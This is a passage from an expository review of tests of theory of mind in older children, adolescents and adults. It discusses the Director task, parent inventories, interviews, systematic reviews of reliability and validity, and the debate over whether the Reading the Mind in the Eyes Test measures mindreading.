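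Cronbach's alpha was 0.76, and a model with a single underlying factor fitted the scores well. Smit and colleagues conclude that the clips measure one construct, which they take to be understanding of thoughts, beliefs and intentions. That conclusion needs a larger study, because a factor analysis with only 61 participants can easily miss a second dimension. Pooling three groups with different averages can also make scores on the clips correlate more strongly than they would within any one group. The shared factor could also partly be skill at explaining things, which the researchers couldn't check because they had no language scores.

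### The Director task

In the tests described so far, the participant watches or reads about other people and then answers questions about them. In the Director task, which Boaz Keysar and colleagues introduced with adults in 2000, the participant has to use what she knows about another person's viewpoint to follow instructions.

The participant faces a set of shelves divided into compartments. A "director" stands on the other side and tells her which objects to move. Some compartments have a back panel, so she can see what is in them but the director can't. Suppose there are three balls, and the smallest is in a compartment with a back panel. The director says, "Move the small ball." He must mean the medium-sized one, since it is the smaller of the two he can see. A participant who reaches for the smallest ball has ignored the director's viewpoint.

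Participants usually know that the director can't see the hidden objects, yet many adults still make this mistake. The mistake is therefore better evidence that people failed to use what they know about another person than that they lack a concept. If mindreading improves after early childhood mostly because people get better at using concepts they already have, this gives the task an advantage over tests that ask directly what someone believes.

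Besides taking the director's viewpoint into account, participants must compare sizes, remember the instruction and resist choosing the object that fits it best. In 2010 Iroise Dumontheil, Ian Apperly and Sarah-Jayne Blakemore gave a computer version of the task to 177 girls and women aged seven to 27, and included a control condition with most of these demands. It had no director, and participants had to ignore objects in compartments with a grey background. Those aged 14 to 17 did as well as adults in the control condition but worse than adults when there was a director. This suggests that people are still getting better at taking someone else's viewpoint into account in late adolescence, and that better memory and self-control don't fully explain the improvement.

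Even with the control, a participant can turn the director's viewpoint into a rule, such as "ignore anything with a panel behind it", and follow it without thinking about him again. Researchers can't tell from a correct move whether she followed a rule or considered what he could see. The task also covers little of what people need to know about each other, because the director differs from the participant only in what he can see.

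### Parents' reports and interviews

In the Theory of Mind Inventory, which Tiffany Hutchins and colleagues developed for autistic people, parents rate how far they agree with statements about their child. Parents can draw on years of observations, whereas performance tests are short and the tester decides when the participant should think about minds. The French version of the inventory has 39 items on emotions, beliefs, desires, intentions and perceptions, and covers ages two to twelve.

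Its scores are very consistent, with an alpha of 0.94 and a correlation of 0.86 between two occasions. But consistent scores can still be wrong, because a mother may misjudge her child in the same way both times. *Psychometric Properties of the Theory of Mind Task Battery (French Version)* (Nader-Grosbois, Simon and colleagues, 2024) compared mothers' answers with how typically developing children aged two and a half to twelve did on 15 questions about illustrated stories. With age held constant, the correlation between the mothers' answers and the children's performance was only 0.19.

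We cannot tell from a weak correlation which source to trust. A mother sees whether her child notices, unprompted, that another child is disappointed, but she has to infer from behaviour what her child understands. She may overestimate a kind child's understanding or underestimate a shy child's. In the same study, mothers rated girls higher than boys, although girls and boys did equally well on the stories. The mothers may have noticed a difference that the stories did not detect, or they may have expected girls to be more perceptive.

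Interviews let people describe their own understanding of minds, with examples from their own lives. The Theory of Mind Assessment Scale, or Th.o.m.a.s., has 37 open questions, and a rater scores each answer from zero to four. For example, the interviewer asks whether people understand why they feel bad, and whether others try to fulfil their desires. The questions form four scales, which cover how interviewees understand their own minds, how other people understand their own minds, how interviewees understand other people, and how other people understand the interviewee.

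In *Psychometric Properties of the Theory of Mind Assessment Scale*, Bosco, Gabbatore and colleagues (2016) tested the interview with 80 Italians aged 11 to 17 and 76 adults. Alphas for the four scales ranged from 0.86 to 0.89. Agreement between raters was weaker, at 0.49 to 0.71, and was lowest for the scale on how others understand the interviewee. The adolescents averaged about three points per answer. The adults averaged about 3.7, which is near the maximum, so the interview has little room to show differences between healthy adults.

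It is doubtful that the four scales measure four separate abilities in healthy people. In the factor analysis, the correlations between the scales ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, and a two-factor model fitted as well as a four-factor one. The researchers still prefer four scales, because another statistical method supported separating them and some clinical groups do badly on some scales but not others. They suggest that the correlations are inflated because every question has the same open format and the same person rated all the answers. If so, the scores partly reflect how well people talk about themselves.

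Only the scale about how other people understand themselves correlated significantly with the Strange Stories, and only at 0.23. Bosco and colleagues had expected this correlation, since both measures concern people other than the participant. But the other three scales correlated with the stories at 0.12 to 0.14, and with 115 participants the difference could easily be due to chance.

A low correlation is not surprising, because the interviewer cannot check answers against what anyone was really thinking. If a boy says he always knows when his friends are upset and gives a thoughtful example, the interviewer learns how he thinks about his friends' feelings, but not whether he is right about them. A film test can show whether he understands a scene when asked about it. To find out whether he notices his friends' feelings without being prompted, a researcher would have to ask people who know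 him or watch him with his friends.

The ages in the table are those of the participants described above, or the intended range for the Inventory.

| Test | Material | Type of answer | Mental states covered | Ages | Main auxiliary demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes Test, adult | 36 photographs of eyes | One of four words | Complex feelings and thoughts, without their content | Adults | Vocabulary |
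| Eyes Test, child | 28 photographs of eyes | One of four simpler words | Feelings and thoughts, without their content | 6–12 | Vocabulary |
| Triangles, free description | 12 silent animations | Spoken description | Intentions to affect another's mind | 16 | Putting movement into words |
| Triangles, multiple choice | The same animations | Type of clip and feelings | Mental interaction, feelings | 16 and adults | Understanding the categories |
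| Silent Film task | Clips from a silent comedy | Explanation in own words | Beliefs, intentions, deception | 7–13 | Following the plot, writing |
| Director task | Shelves and spoken instructions | Moving objects | What another person can see | 7–27 | Resisting the best match |
| ToMotion | 12 filmed school scenes | Spoken or signed answers | Beliefs, intentions, non-literal speech | Adolescents | Describing and explaining |
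| Theory of Mind Inventory | 39 statements (French version) | Parent's rating | Emotions, beliefs, desires, intentions, perceptions | 2–12 | Parent's judgement |
| Th.o.m.a.s. | 37 interview questions | Spoken reflection | Own and others' emotions, desires, beliefs | 11–67 | Talking about oneself |

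## What the systematic reviews found

In a systematic review, researchers collect every study that meets criteria they set in advance, which makes it harder to pick only the studies that suit them. In 2022 the psychologists Christopher Osterhaus and Sandra Bosacki published the main review of mindreading tests for people beyond preschool age. They found that over ten years of research, studies defined advanced theory of mind in many different ways, but five tests made up more than 60% of the measures used. The most popular tests include the Eyes Test, the Strange Stories, the Frith-Happé animations and stories about beliefs about beliefs.

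Osterhaus and Bosacki also carried out three meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies. In two of them, mindreading scores had average correlations of 0.376 with language skills, mostly vocabulary, and 0.152 with inhibition, the ability to hold back an impulse, as reported in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* (Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng, 2024). Squaring these figures shows that language accounts for about 14% of the variation in scores and inhibition for about 2%. The third found no relation with empathy.

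The result for language raises doubts about discriminant validity, but it is an average across all the tests and age groups, so it doesn't show which tests depend most on language or whether language still matters much in adults. The result for empathy is less worrying than it may seem, because people can understand others without sympathizing with them. A bully, for example, can understand exactly what will humiliate a classmate and feel no sympathy for her.

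### Which children's tests reviewers recommend

Poll, Drexler and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive Assessments of Theory of Mind Abilities for School-Age Children*, looked for tests that could help clinicians decide whether a child needs support with mindreading. Hundreds of tasks exist, but many cover only one part of the ability, so they considered only tests that cover both thoughts and emotions. This rules out tests made up entirely of second-order false-belief stories. The reviewers found 27 records on nine tests that qualified, for people aged 5 to 21.

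The reviewers judged the tests by the COSMIN standards, which are guidelines for choosing measurement instruments in health research. To be recommended, a test needs sufficient content validity, meaning that its items are relevant, cover the construct and make sense to the people who take it. It also needs at least low-quality evidence of sufficient internal consistency. Four of the nine tests met both requirements.

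A COSMIN recommendation is therefore weaker than it sounds, because low-quality evidence can come from a single small study, and a test can meet both requirements even if no one has checked whether its scores predict how a child gets on with others.

One of the four tests that Poll and colleagues recommend is the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a questionnaire in which people rate their own empathy and their tendency to see things from other people's point of view. Yeung and colleagues, whose review covers adults, excluded studies that relied only on self-ratings because an earlier meta-analysis had found that people's ratings of their own cognitive empathy barely correlate with their performance. Someone who often misreads her friends may not know it, and so may rate herself highly. The questionnaire may consistently measure how people see themselves, but Poll and colleagues' recommendation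 is not a good reason to use it in place of a performance test.

In 2023, Fu and colleagues reviewed the available measures for younger children. An earlier inventory of tests for children up to age five produced a taxonomy called Abilities in Theory of Mind Space (ATOMS), which divides theory of mind into sub-domains. Those tests often covered only a few sub-domains, procedures varied between studies, and researchers reported little about reliability or validity.

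### What happens when the tests reach adults

Yeung and colleagues carried out a much larger review of tests given to neurotypical adults, meaning adults with no psychiatric or neurodevelopmental diagnosis. They included 273 studies, which used 75 measures and had about 47,640 participants aged 18 to 65. The reviewers wanted to know which measures can show that one neurotypical adult is better at mindreading than another.

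Researchers designed 43 of the 75 measures to find differences between groups of adults, such as people with and without schizophrenia, and only 26 to find differences between individuals. A test that nearly all neurotypical adults pass and many patients fail is well suited to comparing the two groups, but not to ranking the neurotypical adults.

The reviewers counted a ceiling effect when the average score across all the studies that used a measure was above 85% of the maximum. By this rule, 29 measures (49% of those with usable data) had a ceiling effect on at least one scale. The rule is lenient, since the reviewers cite 80% as the usual upper limit for a test that distinguishes well between individuals.

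They looked more closely at the eight measures that at least ten studies had used. Four of these have not come up so far:

- **Hinting Task:** Participants explain what a character means by an indirect remark. If they miss the point, the tester gives them another hint.
- **Picture Stories:** Participants put cartoon pictures in order and answer questions about what the characters think.
- **Imposing Memory Test:** Participants answer questions about stories, some of which involve several layers of thoughts about thoughts.
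- **Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition (MASC):** Participants watch a film and choose the best of four explanations of what a character thinks, feels or intends.

The last column below counts the studies that reported internal consistency for their neurotypical adults.

| Test | Studies that used it | Average score, as % of maximum | Studies reporting internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
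| Eyes Test | 149 | 72% | 45 |
| Strange Stories | 33 | 87% | 6 |
| Faux pas test | 28 | 86% | 6 |
| Hinting Task | 25 | 81% | 6 |
| Picture Stories | 12 | 92% | 2 |
| Imposing Memory Test | 11 | 82% | 2 |
| MASC | 11 | 74% | 3 |
| Frith-Happé animations | 10 | 65% (appropriateness) | 1 |

The Strange Stories, the faux pas test and the Picture Stories all have average scores above 85%. They can still be suitable for children, who score much lower on the Strange Stories. But a researcher who gives the same stories to teenagers should check how close the scores are to the maximum.

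Average scores also vary between studies of the same test. For the Strange Stories, they range from 55% to 99.5%, probably in part because researchers use different stories and scoring rules. Studies used different scoring methods for ten of the 31 measures with open-ended questions. High reliability for one version of a test is therefore weak evidence that another version is reliable.

### Missing evidence and negative evidence

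Yeung and colleagues found no information on reliability for 30 of the 75 measures (40%). For 20 measures (27%), they found no evidence of validity beyond the impression that the items look suitable. Only six measures had any data on test-retest reliability, and only nine had evidence on whether scores relate to social functioning or to outcomes such as the quality of people's relationships.

These gaps leave it unknown whether the tests are good or bad. If nobody has compared a test's scores with people's social lives, the scores might predict them very well or not at all. Evidence that a test is invalid has to come from a study that could have supported the test but did not. There is evidence of this kind against the reliability of the Hinting Task. Five of the six studies that reported its internal consistency in neurotypical adults found values below 0.6.

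The COSMIN standards make a similar distinction. Reviewers advise against an instrument when high-quality evidence shows that one of its properties is insufficient. They class any other instrument that they don't recommend as potentially useful but in need of more research. A clinician might avoid both kinds of test for now. The difference matters more to a researcher, who would need to study an unexamined test but repair or replace one that has failed good studies.

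The table's last column adds up to 71 reports of internal consistency for 279 uses of the eight tests, or about one in four. The missing values can still be a mild warning, because researchers can calculate internal consistency from data they already have, and some may leave it out when it is low. If so, the published values make the tests look better than they are. But some researchers may simply have relied on figures from the original paper, and others may have calculated reliability only for patients and neurotypical adults together, which Yeung and colleagues did not count.

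Two studies looked for a relation between the Strange Stories and social functioning or outcomes in neurotypical adults, and neither found good evidence of one. But a real relation is hard to detect when most people score near the maximum. These results are a reason not to use the Strange Stories to predict which adults will have good relationships, though they are much weaker evidence that mindreading makes no difference to relationships.

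The reviewers' way of counting studies also loses information. They counted a correlation of at least 0.19 with another social measure as support for a test, because 0.19 is the median correlation in research on individual differences. A correlation of 0.18 counts against a test just as much as a correlation of zero. The threshold is also low, since two measures that correlate at 0.19 share less than 4% of their variance. Still, only 63 of the 93 correlations between different mindreading tests reached it, and the reviewers counted only the largest correlation when a study reported several for the same pair of tests.

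### Why popularity is a poor guide

More than half of the 273 studies used the Eyes Test. It is quick, a computer can score it, and researchers can compare their results with those of many earlier studies. These advantages help explain its popularity, but they are not evidence that it measures mindreading rather than, say, vocabulary.

Popular tests have more evidence to judge them by. Of the 45 studies that reported the Eyes Test's internal consistency, 22 reported a value of at least 0.7, the usual minimum, 16 reported a value somewhat below it, and seven reported a poor value. Yeung and colleagues concluded that the most popular test did not have the best reliability or validity.

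The reviewers also warn that a small number of studies can make a rarely used test look more consistent than it is. For example, both studies that examined how the MASC relates to other social measures gave purely positive evidence, compared with 27 of 45 studies for the Eyes Test. But a test with a 60% chance of a positive result in each study, the Eyes Test's rate, would still get two out of two 36% of the time. So we can't yet tell from these studies whether the MASC is better.

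A test can also stay popular because it is already widely used. If most researchers choose it for that reason, little evidence accumulates about the alternatives, and it continues to look like the safe choice.

### Reliability by test and population

*Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations* (Tsui, Wong and colleagues, 2024) pools reliability figures from 90 studies of 27 tests. The studies included 15,599 people without psychiatric diagnoses, 2,771 people with schizophrenia and 690 autistic people, all from samples aged 16 or over. The table gives Cronbach's alpha, with the number of studies in brackets. Two of the tests are new to this report: part three of The Awareness of Social Inference Test, which uses realistic videos of social situations, and the Social Attribution Task, which uses moving shapes.

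| Test | People without a diagnosis | People with schizophrenia | Autistic people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faux pas test | 0.89 (5) | 0.93 (1) | – |
| MASC | 0.78 (2) | – | – |
| Awareness of Social Inference, part three | 0.73 (5) | 0.80 (5) | 0.86 (1) |
| Social Attribution Task, multiple choice | 0.72 (3) | 0.82 (3) | – |
| Eyes Test | 0.65 (31) | 0.69 (3) | 0.77 (1) |
| Picture Stories | 0.64 (2) | 0.84 (2) | 0.72 (1) |
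| Hinting Task | 0.55 (8) | 0.71 (13) | 0.77 (2) |

Tsui and colleagues treat a reliability of 0.70 as acceptable in the early stages of research and prefer at least 0.80 for rigorous experimental and clinical work. They cite a standard of 0.90 to 0.95 for clinical tests. Decisions about individuals need a higher standard because one person's score can contain a large error. Suppose that scores on the Eyes Test have a standard deviation of four points and a reliability of 0.65. The typical error in one person's score is then 4 × √(1 − 0.65), or about 2.4 points. For someone who scores 26 out of 36, a range of two typical errors either side runs from about 21 to 31. These errors partly cancel out in the averages of large groups, but they make the score a poor basis for judging one person.

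Low reliability also tends to lower the observed correlation between mindreading and language. If the mindreading tests had a reliability of 0.65 and the language tests one of 0.90, an observed correlation of 0.376 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.49 between the underlying abilities. Some of the weak relations in this research may therefore be stronger than they appear, including those that are evidence against the tests.

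In the table, alpha is lower for people without a diagnosis than for the clinical groups. Ceiling effects, which lower alpha, are one likely reason. Consistent with this, the Eyes Test had a higher alpha in studies where scores were more spread out.

The differences between groups are less certain than the table suggests. The reviewers formally compared people with schizophrenia and people without a diagnosis on four tests, and alpha differed significantly only for the Hinting Task. Some of the pooled alphas are also very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the MASC in people without a diagnosis runs from 0.40 to 0.93. The interval for the Eyes Test in the same population is narrower, from 0.60 to 0.69, so we can be fairly confident that its average alpha there is below 0.70.

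An earlier meta-analysis estimated the Eyes Test's alpha at 0.73, just above the usual minimum. Tsui and colleagues point out that it drew on studies that mixed clinical and nonclinical participants. Mixed samples usually contain larger differences between people, which raise alpha. Researchers planning to study ordinary teenagers should not rely on the higher figure of 0.73.

The Eyes Test does better on test-retest reliability. When people without a diagnosis took it twice, their scores correlated at 0.71 across five studies. People may therefore differ in stable ways that are specific to certain items. For example, someone who doesn't know the word "aghast" will probably still not know it a month later, and so may get the same photograph wrong again. Repeated errors like this make scores more stable without making the test a better measure of mindreading.

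The Hinting Task had lower test-retest reliability, with a correlation of 0.53 between occasions. Participants who needed an extra hint the first time may remember it the second time, which would raise their scores even if their mindreading had not improved.

These figures don't cover children or younger adolescents, so researchers who test nine-year-olds need to calculate reliability for their own sample.

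### Why the reviewers reach different verdicts

Tsui and colleagues recommend the faux pas test and the MASC. Yeung and colleagues find a ceiling effect in the faux pas test, among others, and conclude that no current measure has strong and consistent evidence to support it. The two assessments are compatible because the faux pas test can have a high alpha and still be too easy.

Suppose that 100 people take a ten-item test, 90 of them get every item right and ten get every item wrong. The average score is 90%, a clear ceiling effect, yet alpha is 1.0 because anyone who passes one item passes them all. The test identifies the ten people who struggle but can't distinguish among the other 90. Scores on the faux pas test are less extreme, but the same reasoning applies, so it may be good for finding adults with serious difficulties but poor for finding the best mindreaders.

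The structure of the faux pas test may also inflate its alpha. The test asks several questions about the same story, and someone who misses the blunder may lose points on the follow-up questions as well. If researchers treat these questions as separate items, the answers will agree partly because they depend on noticing the same blunder. There were also only five studies, and their results differed widely.

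Other reviewers have recommended different tests. Tsui and colleagues report that SCOPE, a large project that evaluates tests of social understanding, recommended the Hinting Task for people with schizophrenia and autistic people, but no mindreading test for people without a diagnosis. In a 2020 review, Gourlay and colleagues judged a modified version of the Strange Stories satisfactory for healthy people of all ages. The reviewers disagree partly because they considered different populations and different versions of the tests. A researcher who doesn't check for whom and for what purpose a test was recommended could find support for almost any of the popular ones.

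Reviewers also disagree about what counts as a measure of mindreading. *Measurement of mentalizing* (2025) uses a broad definition that includes holding mental states in mind, appraising them and reappraising them. It covers 57 text-based measures for adults in the general population, of which 52 concern people's understanding of their own minds and 33 concern unspecified, hypothetical others. In tests like the Sally story, by contrast, test takers have to say what one particular person believes, so two measures labelled "mentalizing" can have little in common.

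To show such differences, the researchers developed an 18-component framework to classify each measure by the aspects of mentalizing it covers and by whose mind is in question. No two measures matched completely, which seems like strong evidence that the field is fragmented.

However, raters using the framework agreed with each other only 75% of the time. If that figure applied separately to each of the 18 components, and disagreements were independent, two raters would classify the same measure identically less than 1% of the time, so even two identical measures would usually look different if different raters classified them. The framework is more useful for comparing what two measures are meant to cover than for proving that no two cover the same thing.

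It also can't show how participants reach their answers. They may be able to answer a question about a character's thoughts from the facts of the story or by recognizing a familiar facial expression. *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* argues that most of the classic tests do not require participants to represent another person's mental state.

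## Whether the tests require reasoning about mental states

François Quesque and Yves Rossetti's *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* (2020) proposes two criteria that a task must meet for a right answer to count as evidence of mindreading.

### The two criteria

A task meets the mentalizing criterion if participants can succeed only by working out a mental state, and not through a simpler process such as a learned association. It meets the nonmerging criterion if participants have to keep the other person's mental state separate from their own.

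*What are they all doing in that restaurant?* (Gabbatore, Bosco and Tirassa, 2024) explains the reasoning behind the nonmerging requirement, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1978 commentary on Premack and Woodruff. Suppose a girl and her friend Tommy both know the biscuits are in the tin, and she predicts he will go to the tin. She may have thought about what Tommy knows, or only about where the biscuits are. If Tommy wrongly thinks they are in the cupboard, these two ways of thinking lead to different predictions. This is why Sally has to be away when Anne moves the marble.

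Tsui and colleagues applied both criteria to the tests in their reliability review and judged that several cartoon tests meet the mentalizing criterion but not the nonmerging one. Readers can work out what a cartoon character intends without setting aside anything they know themselves.

The table applies the criteria to five of the main tests. Montgomery and colleagues report Quesque and Rossetti's own verdicts on false-belief tasks, the Strange Stories, the Eyes Test and the triangles. The verdict on the faux pas test comes from Tsui and colleagues.

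| Test | Verdict | What the participant has to do | Rival route to the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order false belief | Meets both | Give a location that she knows is wrong | Always naming the first hiding place |
| Strange Stories | Meets both | Explain why someone's words don't match the facts or their literal meaning | Stock explanations for familiar situations |
| Faux pas | Meets both | Recognise that the speaker lacks information she has | Knowing good manners and answering "no" |
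| Eyes Test | Fails both | Match a word to a look | Emotion recognition, vocabulary, elimination |
| Triangles | Fails both | Describe or classify movement | Motion cues |

Children can pass even the tests that meet both criteria without reasoning about mental states. In the story about Murat's chocolate, the right answer is the drawer, which is also the first hiding place, so a child who always names the first place would get full marks without thinking about anyone's beliefs. Only 17% of the children's answers were right, so we know that few of them did this, but we could not have known it from the story alone.

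The Strange Stories differ in how easily a child can explain them with a stock phrase, and a single verdict on the whole test hides this difference. If a girl tells her grandmother that she loves a jumper she actually dislikes, "She doesn't want to hurt Gran's feelings" is a good explanation, but a child may have heard it so often that she can repeat it without thinking about either character. *Theory of mind* (Byom and Mutlu, 2013) accordingly lists the Strange Stories as a test of shared knowledge of the world. The captured soldier's double bluff is harder to explain with a stock phrase, because he told the truth and the obvious rule that soldiers lie to the enemy therefore fails.

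On the faux pas test, a child can score the point for the apple pie story by knowing good manners, remembering what kind of pie it was and saying "no" out of habit when the experimenter asks about what the uncle knew. Researchers can detect that habit only if they also check her answers to the control stories. So the test doesn't seem to rule out simpler explanations.

Quesque and Rossetti object to the triangles task because, they argue, people can recognise a type of movement without representing a mental state. When the big triangle nudges the small one towards a door, stops and nudges again, the movement may look like coaxing, much as a limp looks painful. The clip in which one triangle surprises the other is harder to explain this way, because surprise involves a mistaken expectation, but a viewer might still just recognise a typical startled jump.

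Montgomery and colleagues tested this analysis on 207 American students. If it is right, scores on the Strange Stories and on stories with several layers of belief should correlate with each other but not with scores on the triangles. In their factor analysis, however, the triangles grouped with both story tests. The researchers suggest that participants in all three tests use mental states to make sense of characters' actions in a narrative. This counts against a sharp divide between reasoning and perception, although a general skill at following stories could also explain the result. As Quesque and Rossetti would expect, the Eyes Test did not group with the other three. But the students took a ten-photograph version with an internal consistency of only 0.31, so a strong correlation with any other test was very unlikely.

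### The Eyes Test and emotion recognition

Researchers disagree about what the Eyes Test measures. *The 'Reading the mind in the Eyes' test and emotional intelligence* (Megías-Robles, Gutiérrez-Cobo, Baron-Cohen and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a measure of theory of mind, defined as the ability to recognise others' thoughts and feelings. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes of Children Test (RME-C-T)* (Pahnke, Mau-Moeller and colleagues, 2020) calls it one of the most prominent tests of emotion recognition and presents a version with children's faces for that purpose.

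Oakley, Brewer and colleagues (2016), in *Theory of Mind Is Not Theory of Emotion*, tried to separate theory of mind from emotion recognition using alexithymia, a trait that makes it hard for people to recognise their own emotions. Alexithymia is common among autistic people, and earlier studies had linked it to difficulty matching emotion words to faces. The researchers reasoned that if the Eyes Test measures theory of mind, autistic people should score lower than a comparison group with similar levels of alexithymia. If it measures emotion recognition, alexithymia should predict scores and autism should not.

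They compared 19 autistic people with 23 others of similar age, IQ and alexithymia. Participants also took the MASC, the multiple-choice film test.

| Group | Eyes Test (out of 36) | MASC (out of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 26.3 | 31.2 |
| Not autistic | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| High alexithymia | 24.7 | 34.7 |
| Lower alexithymia | 27.4 | 33.2 |

The autistic group did clearly worse on the film but not on the Eyes Test photographs, while people with high alexithymia did worse on the photographs but not on the film. Oakley and colleagues conclude that the Eyes Test measures emotion recognition.

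The pattern is striking, but the study was small, and only 14 participants had high alexithymia. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between autistic and non-autistic people on the Eyes Test runs from about 0.5 standard deviations in favour of the autistic group to 0.7 in favour of the non-autistic group. This rules out a gap as large as the 1.27 standard deviations in the 2001 study of the revised test, but not a moderate one. The results for the film also became less clear when the researchers used questionnaire scores for autistic traits and alexithymia instead of comparing groups. Neither score significantly predicted performance on the film as a whole. Autistic traits were a barely significant predictor in a follow-up analysis that excluded the questions about feelings.

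Later evidence is mixed. *No association between alexithymia and emotion recognition or theory of mind* found neither link in adolescents from a sample with raised levels of autistic traits. If alexithymia is not reliably linked to recognising emotions, it is a poor tool for finding out what the Eyes Test measures.

Oakley and colleagues also discuss a conceptual objection to their view. An emotion is a mental state, so someone who recognises worry in a face has attributed a mental state to another person. They reply that a person can be poor at recognising emotions but not at working out beliefs, or vice versa. Young adults with conduct disorder tend to do badly on the Eyes Test and other emotion tests but about average on other theory of mind tests, while some people with dementia show the reverse pattern. These cases suggest that the two abilities depend on partly different processes,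 but they don't show that only working out beliefs counts as mindreading. If mindreading is defined broadly enough to include recognising emotions, the Eyes Test could measure part of it, but a high score would still be weak evidence that someone can work out what another person believes.

Kittel, Olderbak and Wilhelm (2021), in *Sty in the Mind's Eye*, pooled 61 studies with 8,611 participants to see what Eyes Test scores correlate with.

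| Correlation of the Eyes Test with | Observed | Corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion perception | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Other theory of mind tests | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Vocabulary | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The Eyes Test's correlation with emotion perception is only slightly higher, though in the direction Oakley and colleagues would predict. Tests of emotion perception also often use photographs of faces and a choice of labels, and this shared format alone could raise the correlation. The figures are better evidence that the Eyes Test does not measure any one thing well, because even the corrected correlation with emotion perception accounts for only 23% of the differences in scores.

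### How much the words contribute

In 2019, Betz, Hoemann and Barrett showed people the photographs without the four words and asked them to supply their own. *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, an article by researchers in The Transmitter, compares the results with those of the standard version. People pick the target word about 70% of the time when they have four to choose from. Without the four words, fewer than 10% of the answers were similar in meaning to the target, and only about 40% matched it in being positive, negative or neutral. Choosing among those three at random would produce a match a third of the time.

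Part of this drop was to be expected, because finding a word is harder than recognising one and several words can suit the same face. The 10% figure alone would therefore not be very damaging. The 40% figure is more worrying, because people who can see what someone is feeling should at least know whether the feeling is pleasant.

One photograph shows how the answer options can lead people to the answer. Its options are "aghast", "baffled", "distrustful" and "terrified", all negative. In a 2011 study, participants who saw the photograph without the options rated the expression as positive on average. Many people given the options choose "distrustful", the official answer, perhaps because it seems the least bad of the four.

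Elimination can add many points. Suppose a woman is sure of the right word for 16 of the 36 photographs and can rule out two wrong words for each of the other 20. Guessing between the remaining two gets her about ten more right, for a score of 26, which is close to average. Elimination takes some face reading, since she has to look at the eyes to rule out "terrified", but it also depends on knowing exactly what the words mean. In *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test*, Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015) made a short version of the test from the photographs that best measured a single thing. Scores on it were strongly related to vocabulary but only moderately to emotion perception.

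The answer key also depends on the population. In one study in China, more than 60% of participants chose a word scored as wrong, and fewer than 30% chose the target, so the researchers changed the key. Under the original key, the majority's shared answer would have counted as a failure to read minds.

### The dispute over whether to abandon the Eyes Test

In a 2024 review, Wendy Higgins and colleagues examined 1,461 studies that used the Eyes Test. They looked for six kinds of validity evidence, including internal consistency, factor structure and correlations with related tests. They report in The Transmitter that 63% of the studies provided none of the six, and that the evidence in the others was often poor. They recommend that researchers and clinicians stop using the test.

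They also object to a common argument for the Eyes Test, that autistic people score lower on it. The difference is fairly well established. *The "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" Test in Autism-Spectrum Disorders* (2018), a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that autistic groups had lower scores and that scores depend on verbal IQ. But the argument depends on the assumption that autistic people are worse at mindreading, and some of the evidence for that comes from the Eyes Test. Low scores can also have other causes. Some autistic people find eye contact extremely uncomfortable, and may find it unpleasant to look at 36 pairs of eyes.

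In *How a strong measurement validity review can go astray*, Murphy and Hall (2024) defend the test. They argue that Higgins and colleagues confused whether researchers report validity evidence with whether the test is valid. They also think the review focused too much on internal consistency and factor structure and too little on how scores relate to other measures. They conclude there is no good reason to abandon the test or disregard most findings based on it.

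Murphy and Hall's strongest point is about reporting. The 63% figure reflects what researchers leave out of their papers, and a good test would look just as bad if its users were equally careless about reporting. The pooled correlations also give Murphy and Hall some support, since scores that were only noise would not correlate with emotion perception.

In their reply, *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes* (2024), Higgins and colleagues say that they relied on several kinds of evidence, including relations with other measures, and repeat their recommendation. They also note that Murphy and Hall regard the scores as generally valid for assessing emotion recognition, which is a narrower claim than most users of the test make. Even if Murphy and Hall are right, a researcher studying how well people work out each other's beliefs should choose another test.

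*Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* (Higgins, Savalei and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed nine datasets with between 558 and 9,267 participants each, so its evidence does not depend on what earlier researchers chose to report. Success on one photograph was usually only weakly linked to success on the others. In a typical dataset, whatever the photographs have in common explained only about 12% of the differences in people's answers to an average photograph. Dividing the photographs into positive, negative and neutral ones did not solve the problem. In seven of the nine datasets, at least one photograph also failed the test's original rules for agreement on the right answer.

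The weak links between items, together with the results from people who had to supply their own words, are a good reason not to treat one person's score as a measure of their mindreading, so the call to abandon the test is well supported for that use. But weak links don't show what the items measure. Each answer might depend a little on emotion recognition and a lot on luck, in which case the average of a large group could still be informative. That call therefore seems too strong for comparing large groups on emotion recognition, as long as the researchers also measure vocabulary.

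### Whether the criteria are too strict

Gabbatore and colleagues object to equating theory of mind with explicit reasoning. Someone walking past a restaurant takes it for granted that the people inside are hungry. Hunger is a mental state, but the passer-by doesn't have to reason about it. They compare this with colour vision, since people see in colour all the time but rarely reason about colours. On this view, people understand each other in terms of mental states all the time and stop to reason only when something puzzles them.

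People also use knowledge and cues to read minds. Byom and Mutlu name three sources of accurate inferences about minds: knowledge of the shared context, perception of social cues and interpretation of actions. CRAE's *theoretical limitations on mindreading measures*, from an autism research centre at University College London, points out that most traditional tests provide no information about the characters, so they measure only how well people read strangers. Someone who knows that her brother goes quiet when he is angry can use this to read him correctly, but a test about an unknown boy doesn't let her use such knowledge and may underestimate her ability.

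These objections are convincing as an account of everyday mindreading. If researchers removed every familiar situation and expression from a test, they might be left with logic puzzles that some people solve easily while misreading their own families. But the objections don't justify a test that people can pass without understanding minds. People constantly attribute true beliefs to each other. This is mindreading too, but as Dennett pointed out, an observer can't tell it apart from simply knowing the facts. Success on a task that fails the nonmerging criterion is therefore weak evidence of mindreading, even though the task may involve plenty of it.

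What a participant does with a cue also matters. If a girl sees her friend frown at a present and concludes that he was hoping for something else, she has used the frown to work out a desire. If she only picks "disappointed" from a list, she may have done the same thing, or she may have learned which word goes with that kind of face. Asking her what he had hoped for would help distinguish the two. The Eyes Test can't include such a question because nothing is known about the people in the photographs.

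### What an analysis of the items can show

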